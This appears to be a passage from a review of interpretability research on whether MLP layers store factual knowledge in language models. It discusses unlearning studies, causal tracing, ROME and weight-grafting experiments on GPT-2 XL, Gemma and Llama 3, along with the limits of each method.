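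Work on naturally learned concepts gives some support to the idea that MLPs store knowledge. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) identified weight vectors that encode particular concepts in two open models. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their use, but directly damaging the vectors removed the associated knowledge. This removal is better evidence than a successful replacement, because damaging a vector adds no new answer that could hide the old one. It still can't fully distinguish a vector that stores knowledge from one that the model needs in order to reach it.

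Some researchers still infer where knowledge is stored from activations alone. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) traced 100 entities, found the early and late sites again, and found that severing MLPs caused a larger loss than severing attention. It concludes that the model stores knowledge about entities primarily in MLPs and uses this to justify editing them. The edits may work well, but severing shows only that the answer depends on those MLPs' computation. *Where Identity Lives* (2026), which removes knowledge of people's identities from models that handle images, uses tracing to find MLPs that affect the answer, then separately tests whether they are suitable places to edit by transplanting weights.

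### Moving learned weights between models

A central weakness of ROME as a test of storage is that it writes a new association designed by an optimizer, which shows only what a layer could hold. Transplanting weights avoids this problem because it moves weights that a model learned in ordinary training, so it can show what information they already contain.

In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models on invented facts about films, such as which actors appeared together. They then ran each original model with the fine-tuned weights swapped in at chosen token positions. If the model then named the co-star, the fine-tuned weights at those positions were enough to supply the new fact.

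Using the new weights at the first actor's name and at the last token of the prompt recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned model's performance, while using them everywhere else recovered almost none. Sometimes one of the two positions was enough. A model can therefore add new information to the subject's hidden state early, as in the original account, or retrieve it at the end of the prompt using a hidden state that doesn't already contain it.

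The balance depended on the model. GPT-2 XL seemed to rely most on the processing of the name, and it did much better than the others when the last token kept its old weights. In Gemma and Llama 3, the route at the last token was much stronger, and most of the new information there came from the MLPs and attention output matrices in the last quarter of the network. GPT-2 XL, the model that gave rise to the hypothesis, may therefore fit the hypothesis unusually well, at least for facts learned in fine-tuning.

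These experiments don't establish where the same models store facts from their original training, which involves far more text and many more repetitions. Nief and colleagues replaced all the weights at the actor's name together, so that result doesn't separate the effect of the MLPs from that of attention. They also counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's five most likely next tokens, a looser standard than most editing studies use.
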